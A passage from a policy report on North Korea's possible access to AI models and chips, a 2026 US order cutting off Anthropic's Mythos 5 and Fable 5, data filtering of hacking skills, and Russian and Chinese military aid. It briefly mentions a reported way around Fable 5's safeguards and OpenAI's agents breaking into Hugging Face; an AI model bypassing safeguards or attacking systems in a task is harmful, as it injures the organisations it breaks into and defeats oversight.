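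Speed is a second limit. A chip reads every parameter it is using from memory to produce each word or piece of a word. An RTX 2070 can read 448 GB a second, so it could run the 8-billion-parameter model at about 110 word-pieces a second at best, which is plenty for one person. Ten P100s and ten RTX 2070s have 240 GB of memory between them, enough to hold Llama 3.1, but they would take a third of a second to produce each word-piece, slower than most people read.

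Newer designs make large models easier to run on old chips. A "mixture of experts" model uses only the parts relevant to a request. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from 2025, uses about 32 billion parameters at a time, so 32 old Nvidia P100s could in principle produce up to 45 word-pieces a second. Nvidia's current programming tools no longer support the P100, so engineers would have to use older software, but the main obstacle would be finding and connecting 32 cards. A university could do that, and would then have a model far better than any that fits on a gaming card.

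Serving many users takes much more hardware. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 chips, so the 660 smuggled H100s in the earlier example would run about ten copies. Using the best open model therefore takes dozens of modern chips. That is beyond the equipment listed in the North Korean papers, but a Chinese dealer can easily supply it in a single order.

### The falling cost of a given ability

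The amount of computing a task needs also keeps falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of an Epoch AI study, reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could get 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

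A state that can't buy new chips doesn't gain from all of this fall in price, because some of it comes from better chips and some from companies cutting their profits to compete. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI gets cheaper six times as fast as computing power does. Applied to this fall, that means cheaper computing lowers the price about 1.5-fold a year and everything else lowers it about 8.5-fold, with the two multiplied together. If "everything else" were entirely better models and software, 660 chips could next year do what about 5,600 do today. That is an upper limit, because the 8.5-fold fall also includes cuts in profit margins.

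The fall also slows with time after a model first reaches a given score. Roodman and Bye found a 75-fold yearly fall at first and a 4.7-fold yearly fall two years later. Even the slower rate would cut the chips needed for a fixed job by more than half each year, so chips that North Korea acquired once would become more useful each year until they broke down.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Governments have more power over a model when its developer hasn't published the weights, and in June 2026 the US government tried to use that power. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with safeguards that kept ordinary users from its hacking ability. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, according to the US law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce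 Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the company replied that the method unlocked the hacking ability only in one narrow case and that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

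Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, along with "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter didn't mention Fable 5. On 30 June the department withdrew the whole order, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

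The government cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, if the item might reach the military intelligence service of a listed country, such as China, Russia or North Korea. The bureau has often sent chip companies letters of this kind about named customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published before the grounds were known, nobody had used such a letter on this scale.

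Mayer Brown finds the reasoning novel in several respects. The bureau had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although three opinions it published between 2009 and 2014 said that remote use of software is not an export. And it used a regulation about particular countries' intelligence services to restrict all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its powers.

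The department's strongest argument was about the danger. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The department's claim to control remote use looks weakest, because the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it that power, was still before Congress. The bureau's November rule on rented chips avoids the question of remote use by requiring a licence to ship chips to the data centre. The order at issue in the lawsuit was withdrawn on 30 June, so a court may never decide the question.

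Some people saw the order as another punishment for Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to allow all lawful uses of its models. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called it "cartoonish" that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britons from using American models. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

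### What the order could do about North Korea

The order cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 for 18 days, including North Koreans'. It would have worked badly as a lasting rule because North Koreans already get accounts under false names. A nationality check would have blocked ordinary foreign users, such as a Canadian lawyer, but missed a North Korean using a stolen Ohio driving licence.

The arrangement of 26 June was better suited to the problem, because a short list of organisations that defend power grids and hospitals is hard to join under a false name. The remaining risk is that one of them hires a North Korean, and the second letter also gave the partners' foreign employees access.

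Neither letter could restrict models that anyone can download. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the same month as the order. Less than five months after the order, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out and matched the general score of Fable 5.1, the successor to one of the models the US government had withdrawn. North Korean hackers would have had to wait until November for a comparable model they could run themselves, though it would have been weaker at hacking.

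Washington has shown little interest in restricting open models directly. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of the largest closed models but exempted published ones. The White House's voluntary framework for checking new models also excludes open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Mozilla writes that Washington considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have applied only to American developers and users, while the open models most relevant to this report come from China.

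Restrictions on American models may help Chinese ones. *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, in the Hindustan Times, argues that Washington's unpredictable decisions about access are encouraging customers to switch. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, use of the top American companies' models rose by two thirds between May and June 2026, while use of the Chinese ones tripled. The order probably explains only a small part of that difference, since GLM-5.2 was new and good and Chinese models cost much less. Any such switch affects North Korea indirectly, by giving Chinese companies more reason to keep publishing their models.

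### Moonshot's filter

A developer can also decide what a model learns before publishing it. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot took data related to cyberattacks out of the training text and removed the practice environments in which the model could have learned to attack, but kept general programming, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company said it didn't want to publish weights that would advance the state of the art in hacking. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the published model scored 81.0 per cent, while a similar version trained without the filter scored 90.5 per cent.

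The filter lowered the model's score from about 90 per cent to 81. The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement. It probably removed so little because finding flaws in programs draws on the same skills as writing programs, and Moonshot wanted to sell a model that programs well.

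Filtering training data is still harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because the model has less hidden skill for a user to recover. A user who wants the missing skill has to teach it to the model, which takes examples and computing power. North Korea's hackers have written malicious software for more than a decade, so they have the examples. Computing power is the harder part, because fine-tuning a model of three trillion parameters takes far more memory than running it. Smaller open models are much easier to retrain, but they have less skill to begin with.

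Filtering a model also helps less if a rival publishes an equally good one unfiltered, because hackers will download the rival's. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, says the most advanced abilities should be open to everyone as far as possible, according to the same account of Raschka's work.

### Weights and fissile material

Some strategists want governments to control AI as they control the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. The best-known statement of this view is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their most direct comparison is between AI chips and fissile material. They also want the weights of dangerous models guarded, because publishing them is proliferation that nobody can reverse.

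Hendrycks and his co-authors start from the worry that capable AI will let a terrorist group or a rogue state do things that once took a large staff of experts, such as engineering a virus or shutting down a power grid. This is more persuasive for a terrorist group than for North Korea, which already has trained scientists and nuclear weapons. North Korea mostly gains a larger number of competent hackers. So the premise holds for theft and sabotage, but there is little public evidence either way about weapons design.

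The next premise is that controlling a scarce ingredient can stop a weapon from spreading. This has worked fairly well with nuclear weapons. The basic design of a simple bomb has been public for decades, but making highly enriched uranium takes a large plant, and a group without the uranium can't build a bomb. North Korea got past this barrier by building its own plants, which took many years.

The argument applies to AI only if AI has a similar ingredient. Before publication, a model's weights look like one. They are very expensive to make, only a few companies have them, and guards and locked servers can protect them. The strongest objection is that weights can be copied easily and without limit. Inspectors can notice the theft of ten kilograms of plutonium by weighing the stock, but copying a file leaves the original in place. That much plutonium is enough for one or two bombs, while a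 thief with weights can supply every government and gang in the world. In this respect weights are more like a bomb's blueprint than its fissile material, and blueprints have spread widely. For example, a Pakistani smuggling network sold one to Libya.

Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that because weights are easy to copy, developers should guard them more strictly before the first leak. That is right for closed models, but it doesn't help with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already on drives all over the world. A rule for future models will work only if every leading developer follows it.

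The comparison with uranium fits chips better, since they are physical, scarce and countable, but small users need few of them. A bomb requires a minimum amount of uranium, whereas a ministry with half as many chips still gets half as many answers, and even the largest open models need only a few dozen chips. Tracking chips could therefore limit how many automated hackers North Korea runs, but it couldn't keep the country from having a good model.

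Control can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He seems right about hospitals, which are slow to install even existing security patches, but not about big technology companies.

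The last premise is that rival powers share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from others, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons during the Cold War. China has taken some steps to do so. In October 2026 its government proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and to restrict tools that search for software flaws. The draft mentions the danger to China's own infrastructure and defence industry, a more reliable motive than goodwill towards the United States. But Chinese companies win customers by publishing their best models, and it isn't clear that Beijing would count publishing a general-purpose model as exporting a hacking tool.

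If Beijing did restrict publication, it would mainly delay North Korea, and how much that would help depends on the threat. AISI describes the months between a closed model and its open equivalent as time for defenders to prepare, and four to seven months is long enough to find and fix many flaws in browsers and banking software. The delay would help much less against a new virus, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

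## What sanctions monitors report of Russian and Chinese help

North Korea can download an AI model without anyone's permission, but it needs another government's help to get air defence systems, submarine reactors and experience of modern war. Russia has provided some of this help since 2023 in return for shells and soldiers. China sustains the North Korean economy and gives less openly military help. Most of the public record on Russia comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments that took over sanctions monitoring after Russia shut down the UN panel.

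### What each side sent

The main document is MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), which covers January 2024 to April 2025. MSMT reports that in 2024 North Korea sent Russia up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds, at least 100 ballistic missiles, and more than 200 heavy guns, rocket launchers and support vehicles. North Korea also sent over 11,000 soldiers late that year.

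In return, Russia sent short-range air defence systems, including at least one Pantsir, a vehicle that fires guns and missiles at aircraft and drones. It also supplied jamming equipment and showed North Koreans how to operate it. Russian instructors trained the North Korean soldiers in artillery, drones and trench fighting. Russia also gave North Korea data on how its missiles had performed, which improved their guidance. Between March and October 2024, it delivered more than a million barrels of refined oil, over twice the UN's annual limit.

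The oil is the best documented of these, because the Open Source Centre, a British research group, and the BBC counted 43 tanker visits to a terminal in Russia's Far East. The rest depends on secret intelligence. MSMT attributes the Pantsir, the missile data and the training each to "an MSMT participating state" without naming the state, so a reader can't tell whether the claims come from one government or several. For the air defence systems it also cites South Korea's national security adviser, which adds little because South Korea belongs to the MSMT and may be the unnamed state.

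Some of these claims are now easier to check. *Strategic Opportunism* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), reports that North Korea also received one to three naval Pantsirs and mounted them on its new destroyers, which state media have photographed. The transfer of jamming equipment is harder to confirm, because although PISM cites reports that North Korea uses it against GPS signals, the country was already jamming South Korean GPS receivers in 2010.

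The evidence for what North Korea sent is much better, because Ukrainians can recover the debris. Conflict Armament Research, which examines weapons recovered from battlefields, found Korean characters on parts of a missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024. Another missile had components marked "113", possibly the year 2024 in the North Korean calendar, so it may have reached Ukraine within months of being made.

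The evidence for the ammunition totals is weaker than the evidence for the missiles. The Open Source Centre used open sources to estimate 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds over 20 months, well below the 9 million that one MSMT state gave for 2024 alone. RUSI's figure of 15 million shells appears to be the upper end of another estimate, which PISM traces to South Korean military intelligence. The agency counted about 33,000 containers by February 2026 and said they may have held up to 15 million rounds. That is about 455 shells, or 20 tonnes, per container, which would require nearly every container to be full of one kind of shell.

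The claim about missile data matters most for the nuclear balance, since the same missiles can carry nuclear warheads. After each firing, engineers can compare the missile's actual path and landing point with the planned ones and correct the guidance. Ukrainian officials told Reuters in February 2025 that the missiles had been missing by one to three kilometres and were now landing within 50 to 100 metres. PISM's *Russia Supports North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Programmes* (2025) relays reports that experts from KBM, a Russian missile design company, made the corrections. These are two lines of evidence that accuracy improved, and Ukraine could measure the craters. Neither shows how much of the correction reached the missiles that North Korea keeps at home.

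### Accusers and denials

All eleven MSMT governments oppose North Korea's nuclear programme and support Ukraine, so they have reasons to publicise violations but not evidence that Russia has refused a request. Their interests differ somewhat. PISM describes the current South Korean government as non-confrontational towards both Pyongyang and Moscow, and South Korea probably has the best intelligence on the North. *The DPRK's War Dividend in Ukraine*, from the Stockholm institute ISDP, says the MSMT lacks the investigative reach of the old UN panel, which could send its own experts to Kharkiv to examine a missile.

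North Korea mostly disputes the monitors' legitimacy. In January 2026 its UN mission called the team's activities unlawful, according to tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. Hou (2026) reports in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* that it called the team a "ghost group" in September. The next month the eleven states and the European Union reaffirmed that they would continue monitoring, and North Korea's foreign ministry dismissed their statement as a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

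These denials have a bad record. In October 2024 a North Korean diplomat at the UN dismissed reports of North Korean troops in Russia as groundless rumours. Six months later both governments confirmed the deployment, and Kim Jong Un took credit for the decision. The monitors' members were right about their most surprising claim. But this is only weak evidence for their claims about transfers that nobody can photograph, such as missile data, because those transfers don't leave graves and prisoners behind as a troop deployment does.

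### The treaty and the agreements after it

Vladimir Putin and Kim signed the Treaty on Comprehensive Strategic Partnership in Pyongyang on 19 June 2024. TRANSCEND Media Service's *Full Text of Russia-North Korea Strategic Agreement* (2024) reprints an unofficial English translation. Under Article 4, if one country suffers an armed attack and finds itself in a state of war, the other "will immediately provide military and other assistance with all means at its disposal". The assistance must comply with the UN Charter's article on self-defence and with both countries' laws, which leaves each government some room to decide what it must provide. Article 8 provides for joint work to strengthen defence.

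In Article 10 of their partnership treaty, Russia and North Korea promise to encourage joint research in space, biology, peaceful nuclear energy, artificial intelligence and information technology. The summary in TASS's *KCNA releases text of comprehensive strategic partnership treaty with Russia* also mentions AI, so its inclusion isn't a translation error. Of these fields, Resolution 2321 restricts space and nuclear science most tightly and leaves AI largely to Russia's judgement. No public evidence shows that a joint AI project has started.

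Article 16 has had less attention but bears directly on chips. Russia and North Korea each promise not to apply "unilateral coercive measures" to goods, services or information going to the other. Moscow considers American export controls to be such measures, but UN sanctions aren't unilateral and still bind Russia. The two countries also agree to limit the spread of information that others could use to impose such measures, which amounts to agreeing to hide evidence from monitors like the MSMT. Article 17 nevertheless commits them to fight the financing of weapons proliferation.

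In April 2026 the Russian defence minister, Andrei Belousov, told Kim in Pyongyang that Moscow was ready to sign a military cooperation plan for 2027 to 2031 by the end of the year. The Korea Herald's *N. Korea, Russia signal next step in military ties with 5-year plan* notes that North Korean state media reported the meeting but did not mention the plan. Lim Eul-chul of Kyungnam University thinks the plan prepares for the period after the war in Ukraine and could include technology transfers and joint production. By early December neither government had announced a signing.

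Russia and North Korea have made several smaller agreements. On 12 October Russia's emergencies ministry offered North Korean specialists free courses in Vladivostok from 2027 to 2031, lasting six months to two years, according to Info7's *Rusia capacitará a rescatistas norcoreanos tras nuevo acuerdo*. The courses cover disaster response, including how to fly drones. On 27 November a joint committee in Pyongyang agreed to cooperate more on trade and electric power (The Korea Times' *N. Korea, Russia hold economic cooperation meeting, agree to boost joint projects* (2026)). More reliable power would help the whole country, including any computing centres.

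The agreement that most suggests Russian help is about protecting secrets. *Russia, North Korea signed agreement on protecting classified information* (Bremer, 2026) reports that Russia's security service, the FSB, and North Korea's State Intelligence Bureau have agreed to protect each other's classified information, up to Russia's highest grade of state secret. Russia has rarely included that grade in such agreements. The agreement doesn't prove that the two countries have shared secrets, but governments seldom sign one unless they expect to.

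### Satellites and submarines

In October 2024 South Korea's defence minister said North Korea was "very likely to ask for" Russian technology for tactical nuclear weapons, intercontinental missiles, reconnaissance satellites and submarines. People have since often cited this list as what Russia is giving, though he spoke only of what North Korea would request.

The argument that Russia helped North Korea with satellites rests mostly on timing. Kim visited Russia's Vostochny spaceport in September 2023, and Putin offered to help. Two months later, after two failures that year, North Korea put its first reconnaissance satellite into orbit. PISM thinks Russian involvement was probably instrumental, though it misdates the success to May 2023, when the first attempt failed. Two months is long enough to give advice on fixing a faulty rocket but hardly long enough to help build a new one. Russia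 could have helped for another six months before the next launch, in May 2024, but that rocket exploded.

In September 2025 South Korea's military said it had intelligence suggesting that Russia had supplied North Korea with two or three propulsion modules from decommissioned submarines, including a reactor, a turbine and a cooling system. The military was still trying to verify this. A month later PISM was already writing that the reactor would "certainly help" North Korea's naval nuclear forces.

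John Ford of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told Defense News in February 2026 that he was "very skeptical" of such transfers. He thinks a transfer of propulsion technology is unlikely and a transfer of warhead designs impossible. He argues that the Russian officials who guard reactor secrets would object because South Korean spies might obtain them from North Korea, though Putin could overrule the officials. He thinks Russia pays North Korea mainly in cash. Peter Roberts of the University of Exeter, however, told the British Parliament that Russia had already traded away its missile knowledge and might now have to offer submarine expertise. Ford's reasons seem stronger, because he explains why Russia would refuse, while Roberts assumes that Moscow has nothing else to offer. South Korea's intelligence would settle the question if it is right, but Seoul has not published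 it.

PISM lists other transfers that would be easy to hide, such as low-enriched uranium labelled as reactor fuel, or small amounts of tritium, a form of hydrogen that raises the yield of a warhead. It concedes that there is no clear evidence of full-scale Russian help with the nuclear programme. ISDP goes further, arguing that even without "incontrovertible proof" the timing of North Korea's advances fits a flow of Russian technology. The timing does fit, but it also fits progress by North Korea's own engineers, who, as Ford points out, have surprised foreign analysts before by building a bomb and fitting it to a missile sooner than expected.

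### The drone factory

The most likely route for AI-related skills to reach North Korea is through Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan where Russia builds the Geran, its version of an Iranian long-range attack drone. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) states that North Koreans are making military drones there and that Russia disguises workers as students. Russia issued 36,413 visas to North Koreans in 2025, 35,839 of them student visas.

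The usual figure of 12,000 North Korean drone workers in Russia comes from one Ukrainian forecast, and none of the later sources that repeat it gives a new count. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia intended to employ "roughly 12,000" North Koreans at Alabuga by the end of the year, according to Long War Journal's *North Korean workers to make Russian drones, Ukrainian intel says*. In March 2026 Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2026), who study satellite images for the American think tank CSIS, wrote of "reported recruits of up to 12,000". A month later PISM cited them for the statement that North Korea may have sent *at least* 12,000. By October Victor Cha, one of the three, was citing Ukrainian estimates that up to 12,000 had been assigned to Alabuga.

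The monitors estimate that as many as 25,000 North Koreans work in Russia's drone industry, according to The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026). But they put all North Korean workers in Russia at 15,000 to 30,000 at the end of 2025. Even at the top of that range, 25,000 drone workers would leave only 5,000 for construction, forestry and textiles, where North Koreans in Russia have long worked. In June 2025 the Japanese broadcaster NHK reported a plan to send 25,000 to Alabuga, so the monitors' estimate may also be based on a plan. Alabuga doesn't seem to have enough housing for that many. CSIS counted 67 finished housing units there, with room for about 20,000 people.

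What the workers learn depends on who they are. 38 North's *Alabuga* (2025) noted that Alabuga's recruitment programme prefers young women and that North Korea might send the sort of workers it sends to Chinese seafood plants, though it thought technicians and researchers would probably go too. Cha and Joseph Kim of the George W. Bush Institute argue that technicians will bring home "invaluable lessons" from a mass-production line and from Russia's constant changes to the drone (The Korea Times' *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (2026)). This inference is reasonable for production but weaker for AI, because an ordinary Geran flies to fixed coordinates by satellite and inertial navigation, without recognising targets. Ukraine has recovered other Russian drones that carry a small Nvidia computer for finding targets, but nobody has reported North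 Koreans building those.

### Which help involves AI

Very little of what Russia has reportedly given North Korea involves AI. The table sorts the claims that involve or could involve AI. "Documented" means that outsiders can check the evidence or that both sides admit the claim is true.

| Form of help | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research papers with Chinese universities | The papers themselves | Documented, with no direct military use found |
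| A promise of joint AI research with Russia | The 2024 treaty | Promise documented, no known project |
| Drone training for North Korean soldiers | One MSMT state | Reported by officials |
| Work in Russian drone factories | MSMT and Ukrainian intelligence | Reported by officials |
| Skills for building drones that find their own targets | Reasoning from the factory work | Inferred by analysts |
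| Russian combat footage for training AI models | None public | Only feared |
| Advanced chips from Russia or China | None public | Only feared |
| Jointly made AI hacking tools | Experts' speculation | Only feared |

North Korean researchers also presented image-recognition work at a conference in Russia in June 2026, so there is at least some open contact between scientists.

Combat footage deserves more attention than its grade suggests, because target recognition depends on pictures that are hard to get. Russia has more pictures of Western equipment in combat than any other country friendly to Pyongyang. Some of that equipment, such as the Patriot air defence system, also protects South Korea. Russia could copy the footage onto a few hard drives, and monitors would not detect the transfer by counting tankers or studying satellite images. North Korea may not need to ask for footage, since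 its own drone operators in the Kursk region could have kept their recordings. But fields in Kursk don't look much like Korean hills, and a model trained on images of one can do badly on the other.

The evidence of cooperation on hacking is weaker. NK News' *How North Korea could work with Russia to curtail internet* quoted experts in 2024 who thought the two countries could develop AI tools together. PISM says cooperation between Russian and North Korean hackers has probably increased, because North Korean groups have used the same tools or infrastructure as the Russian groups Qilin, Medusa and Gamaredon. But Qilin and Medusa are criminal gangs that rent out their software, so North Koreans who use it may only be customers.

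### Why Russia might stop

Moscow's motive is the war. RUSI argues that Putin puts short-term battlefield gains above any damage to Russia's reputation, and that the partnership is also a deliberate show of defiance towards the United States. North Korea would still be a useful supplier if the war ended with Russia's stocks empty and its factories unable to refill them. RUSI says the five-year plan may be a sign that Russia wants the partnership to outlast the fighting.

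Russia's strongest reason to hold back is that North Korea could aim its missiles at Russia. PISM thinks Russia is unlikely to help with solid-fuel intercontinental missiles or multiple warheads because these could cover all of Russia and expose it to nuclear blackmail. Russia has less reason to withhold help with short-range missiles, since it fires those itself. It also has to worry about theft. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *North Korea steps up on several fronts* warns that North Korean diplomats now actively gather intelligence in Russia and China too.

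North Korea doesn't always need the Kremlin's approval to get Russian weapons technology. According to RUSI, O Yong Ho, an official at the North Korean embassy in Moscow, obtained handwritten instructions for making solid rocket fuel from a scientist in Russia between 2016 and 2020. He also obtained a computer drawing of a Soviet cruise missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. Russia was then still voting for UN sanctions, or at least not blocking the panel. Such deals should be easier now that thousands more North Koreans are in Russia on student visas.

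A September 2025 study, which PISM cites, valued North Korea's arms deliveries at $5.6 billion to $9.8 billion and the food, oil and military equipment it got back at $457 million to $1.19 billion. By those estimates, Pyongyang gave at least four times what it received, which makes people suspect a hidden payment. Technology could fill the gap, but so could cash, soldiers' wages or debt, and nobody knows what price the two sides agreed for old shells. The gap may also mean that North Korea has little bargaining power. It has seen how little Russia did when the United States seized Venezuela's president and attacked Iran, and PISM thinks it doubts that Russia would fight for it in Korea.

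### China's part

North Korea's economy depends on China, which accounted for 98 per cent of the country's recorded foreign trade in 2024, worth $2.64 billion. Russia officially reported $52.9 million in trade with North Korea for the first five months of that year, but its real share is higher because official data often leave out sanctioned goods. MSMT also estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 North Korean workers are in China, more than in Russia, although the UN required every country to send them home by 2019. About 10,000 new workers arrived in China between January 2025 and January 2026.

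China's known contribution to North Korean AI is scientific. Researchers at its universities have written dozens of papers with North Koreans, some after the UN restricted such work. Kim Sang-bae thinks these contacts could give North Korea access to Chinese dual-use technology (civilian products with military uses), and says it reportedly became more interested in such technology after seeing the American strikes on Iran.

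Chinese goods may help North Korea more than Chinese scientists do. Bermudez, Cha and Jun relay reports that China supplies the Alabuga zone in Tatarstan with dual-use components and machine tools, partly through a freight terminal seven kilometres away. If so, North Koreans there are learning to build a drone out of Chinese parts. They would need the same parts to build it at home, and China borders North Korea. Beijing could therefore have more influence than Moscow over whether North Korea uses those skills to produce drones.

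Chinese officials say little about this, and when reporters ask about North Korea and Russia, the foreign ministry usually replies that relations between two sovereign states are their own business. According to PISM, joint statements by Putin and Xi Jinping since May 2024 have stopped mentioning the removal of nuclear weapons from the Korean peninsula, and in May 2025 the two governments called for an end to UN sanctions on North Korea.

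China has reason for restraint because it wants no war on its border and doesn't want Pyongyang to play it off against Moscow. PISM thinks North Korea is already doing so, and that this is why Beijing resumed high-level contacts in 2025. This rivalry could lead China to press Kim to behave, or to offer him more so that he depends less on Russia. RUSI recommends that Western governments ask Beijing to urge restraint, which is probably worth trying because China has its own interest in restraint.

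### China and Pakistan

Pakistan shows how much China supplies to a nuclear-armed partner when no UN embargo prevents it. China provided 81 per cent of Pakistan's arms imports in 2020 to 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It sells Pakistan fighter jets, air defence systems and ships, and in 2025 it launched observation satellites for the country.

Some of this equipment worked in the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan. American officials told Reuters that Pakistan's Chinese-made J-10 fighters had shot down at least two Indian aircraft. India displayed wreckage of a PL-15, the long-range Chinese missile that the J-10 carries, confirming that Pakistan had fired it. India later admitted losing aircraft without saying how many, and the two governments still give incompatible totals.

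Pakistani officials credit a network that combined data from aircraft, ground radars and satellites. In such a network, a radar plane far behind the front can track the target and send its position to a fighter, which can then fire without switching on its own radar, which would warn the enemy pilot. The radar plane was Swedish, so Pakistan's engineers deserve some of the credit for making it work with Chinese fighters.

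India and Pakistan disagree about whether China gave live help. In July 2025 Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, deputy chief of the Indian army, said China had given Pakistan "live inputs" on the positions of important Indian weapons during the crisis. He didn't explain how India knew. Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, rejected the claim of outside support, and China's foreign ministry said its cooperation with Pakistan wasn't aimed at any third country. By the grades used above, the missiles are documented and the live targeting data are reported by officials of a hostile state.

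AI ranks lower still. Pakistan's air force opened an AI centre in 2020, but there is no good public evidence that Chinese AI chose targets in 2025, and radar, missiles and data links are enough to explain what happened.

China gives Pakistan this help because Pakistan ties down India, China's rival, whereas a stronger North Korea brings more American forces to China's coast. China's only formal defence treaty, signed in 1961, is with North Korea, yet China has armed Pakistan far better.

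## What history shows about great-power help to nuclear programmes

In the 1980s, China gave Pakistan a nuclear bomb design and highly enriched uranium to go in it. Strong states have helped enough weaker ones pursue nuclear weapons for political scientists to compare them with states that got no help. These studies are the closest available evidence of what happens when a strong state gives dangerous technology to a weaker one.

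### Who gave help, and who got the bomb

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, built a data set on what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), he counts a state as a recipient if another state helped it design or build a nuclear weapon, gave it a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped it with a plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium from spent fuel. Reactors, scientific exchanges and missiles don't count. He included a case only if at least two sources confirmed it, and found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000.

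| Supplier | Recipients | Recipients that built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| France | Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Egypt | Israel, Pakistan |
| China | Pakistan, Iran, Algeria | Pakistan |
| Pakistan | Iran, Libya, North Korea | North Korea |
| Soviet Union | China | China |
| Italy | Iraq | None |
| West Germany | Brazil | None |

Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the chance that a state without the bomb will get it in a given year. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, nuclear-armed allies, democracy and trade, he found that sensitive help multiplied the chance by about eight. Judging by his standard error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from two to 28. Having heavy industry multiplied the chance by about 31, so a state's own factories seem to have mattered more than foreign help.

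Suppliers may choose customers who already want a bomb and would be more likely to get one anyway. Kroenig therefore reran the model on only the 18 states that had a weapons programme, and help still multiplied the chance of getting a bomb by more than four.

All of these figures, including the eightfold one, depend on very few countries. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive help. (The data end before North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006.) The result held when Kroenig removed any one of the three, but it was no longer statistically significant when he removed any two. As he notes in an endnote, this is unsurprising because only one case was left.

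States that received help are also hard to separate from those that did not. Kroenig uses Egypt as his main example of a state that wanted the bomb, found no supplier and failed, but he also lists Egypt as receiving French help with plutonium.

In *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler reran his analysis with fuller measures of state capacity, including an index of national power, and report that this overturns his result. Their objection is strongest for China, a huge country whose leaders had decided to build a bomb before the Soviet Union began to help in 1958. Soviet help stopped in 1960, and China tested its first weapon four years later. The objection is weaker for Israel, which had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor in 1958. France then built it a large reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon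 design and let Israelis watch French nuclear tests. Israel had a weapon by 1967, and it is hard to see how it could have done so alone.

Kroenig's data cover only the step from no bomb to a first bomb, which North Korea has already taken. American help to Britain, which had tested its first weapon in 1952, is a closer precedent for what Russia might do now. Under a 1958 agreement, the United States shared weapon designs with Britain and sold it a complete submarine reactor. HMS Dreadnought entered service with that reactor in 1963, about three years before the first submarine with a British one. If South Korea is right that Russia has sent submarine reactor parts to North Korea, the help could save North Korea more time than it saved Britain, because North Korean industry is much weaker than Britain's was.

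### Why suppliers help

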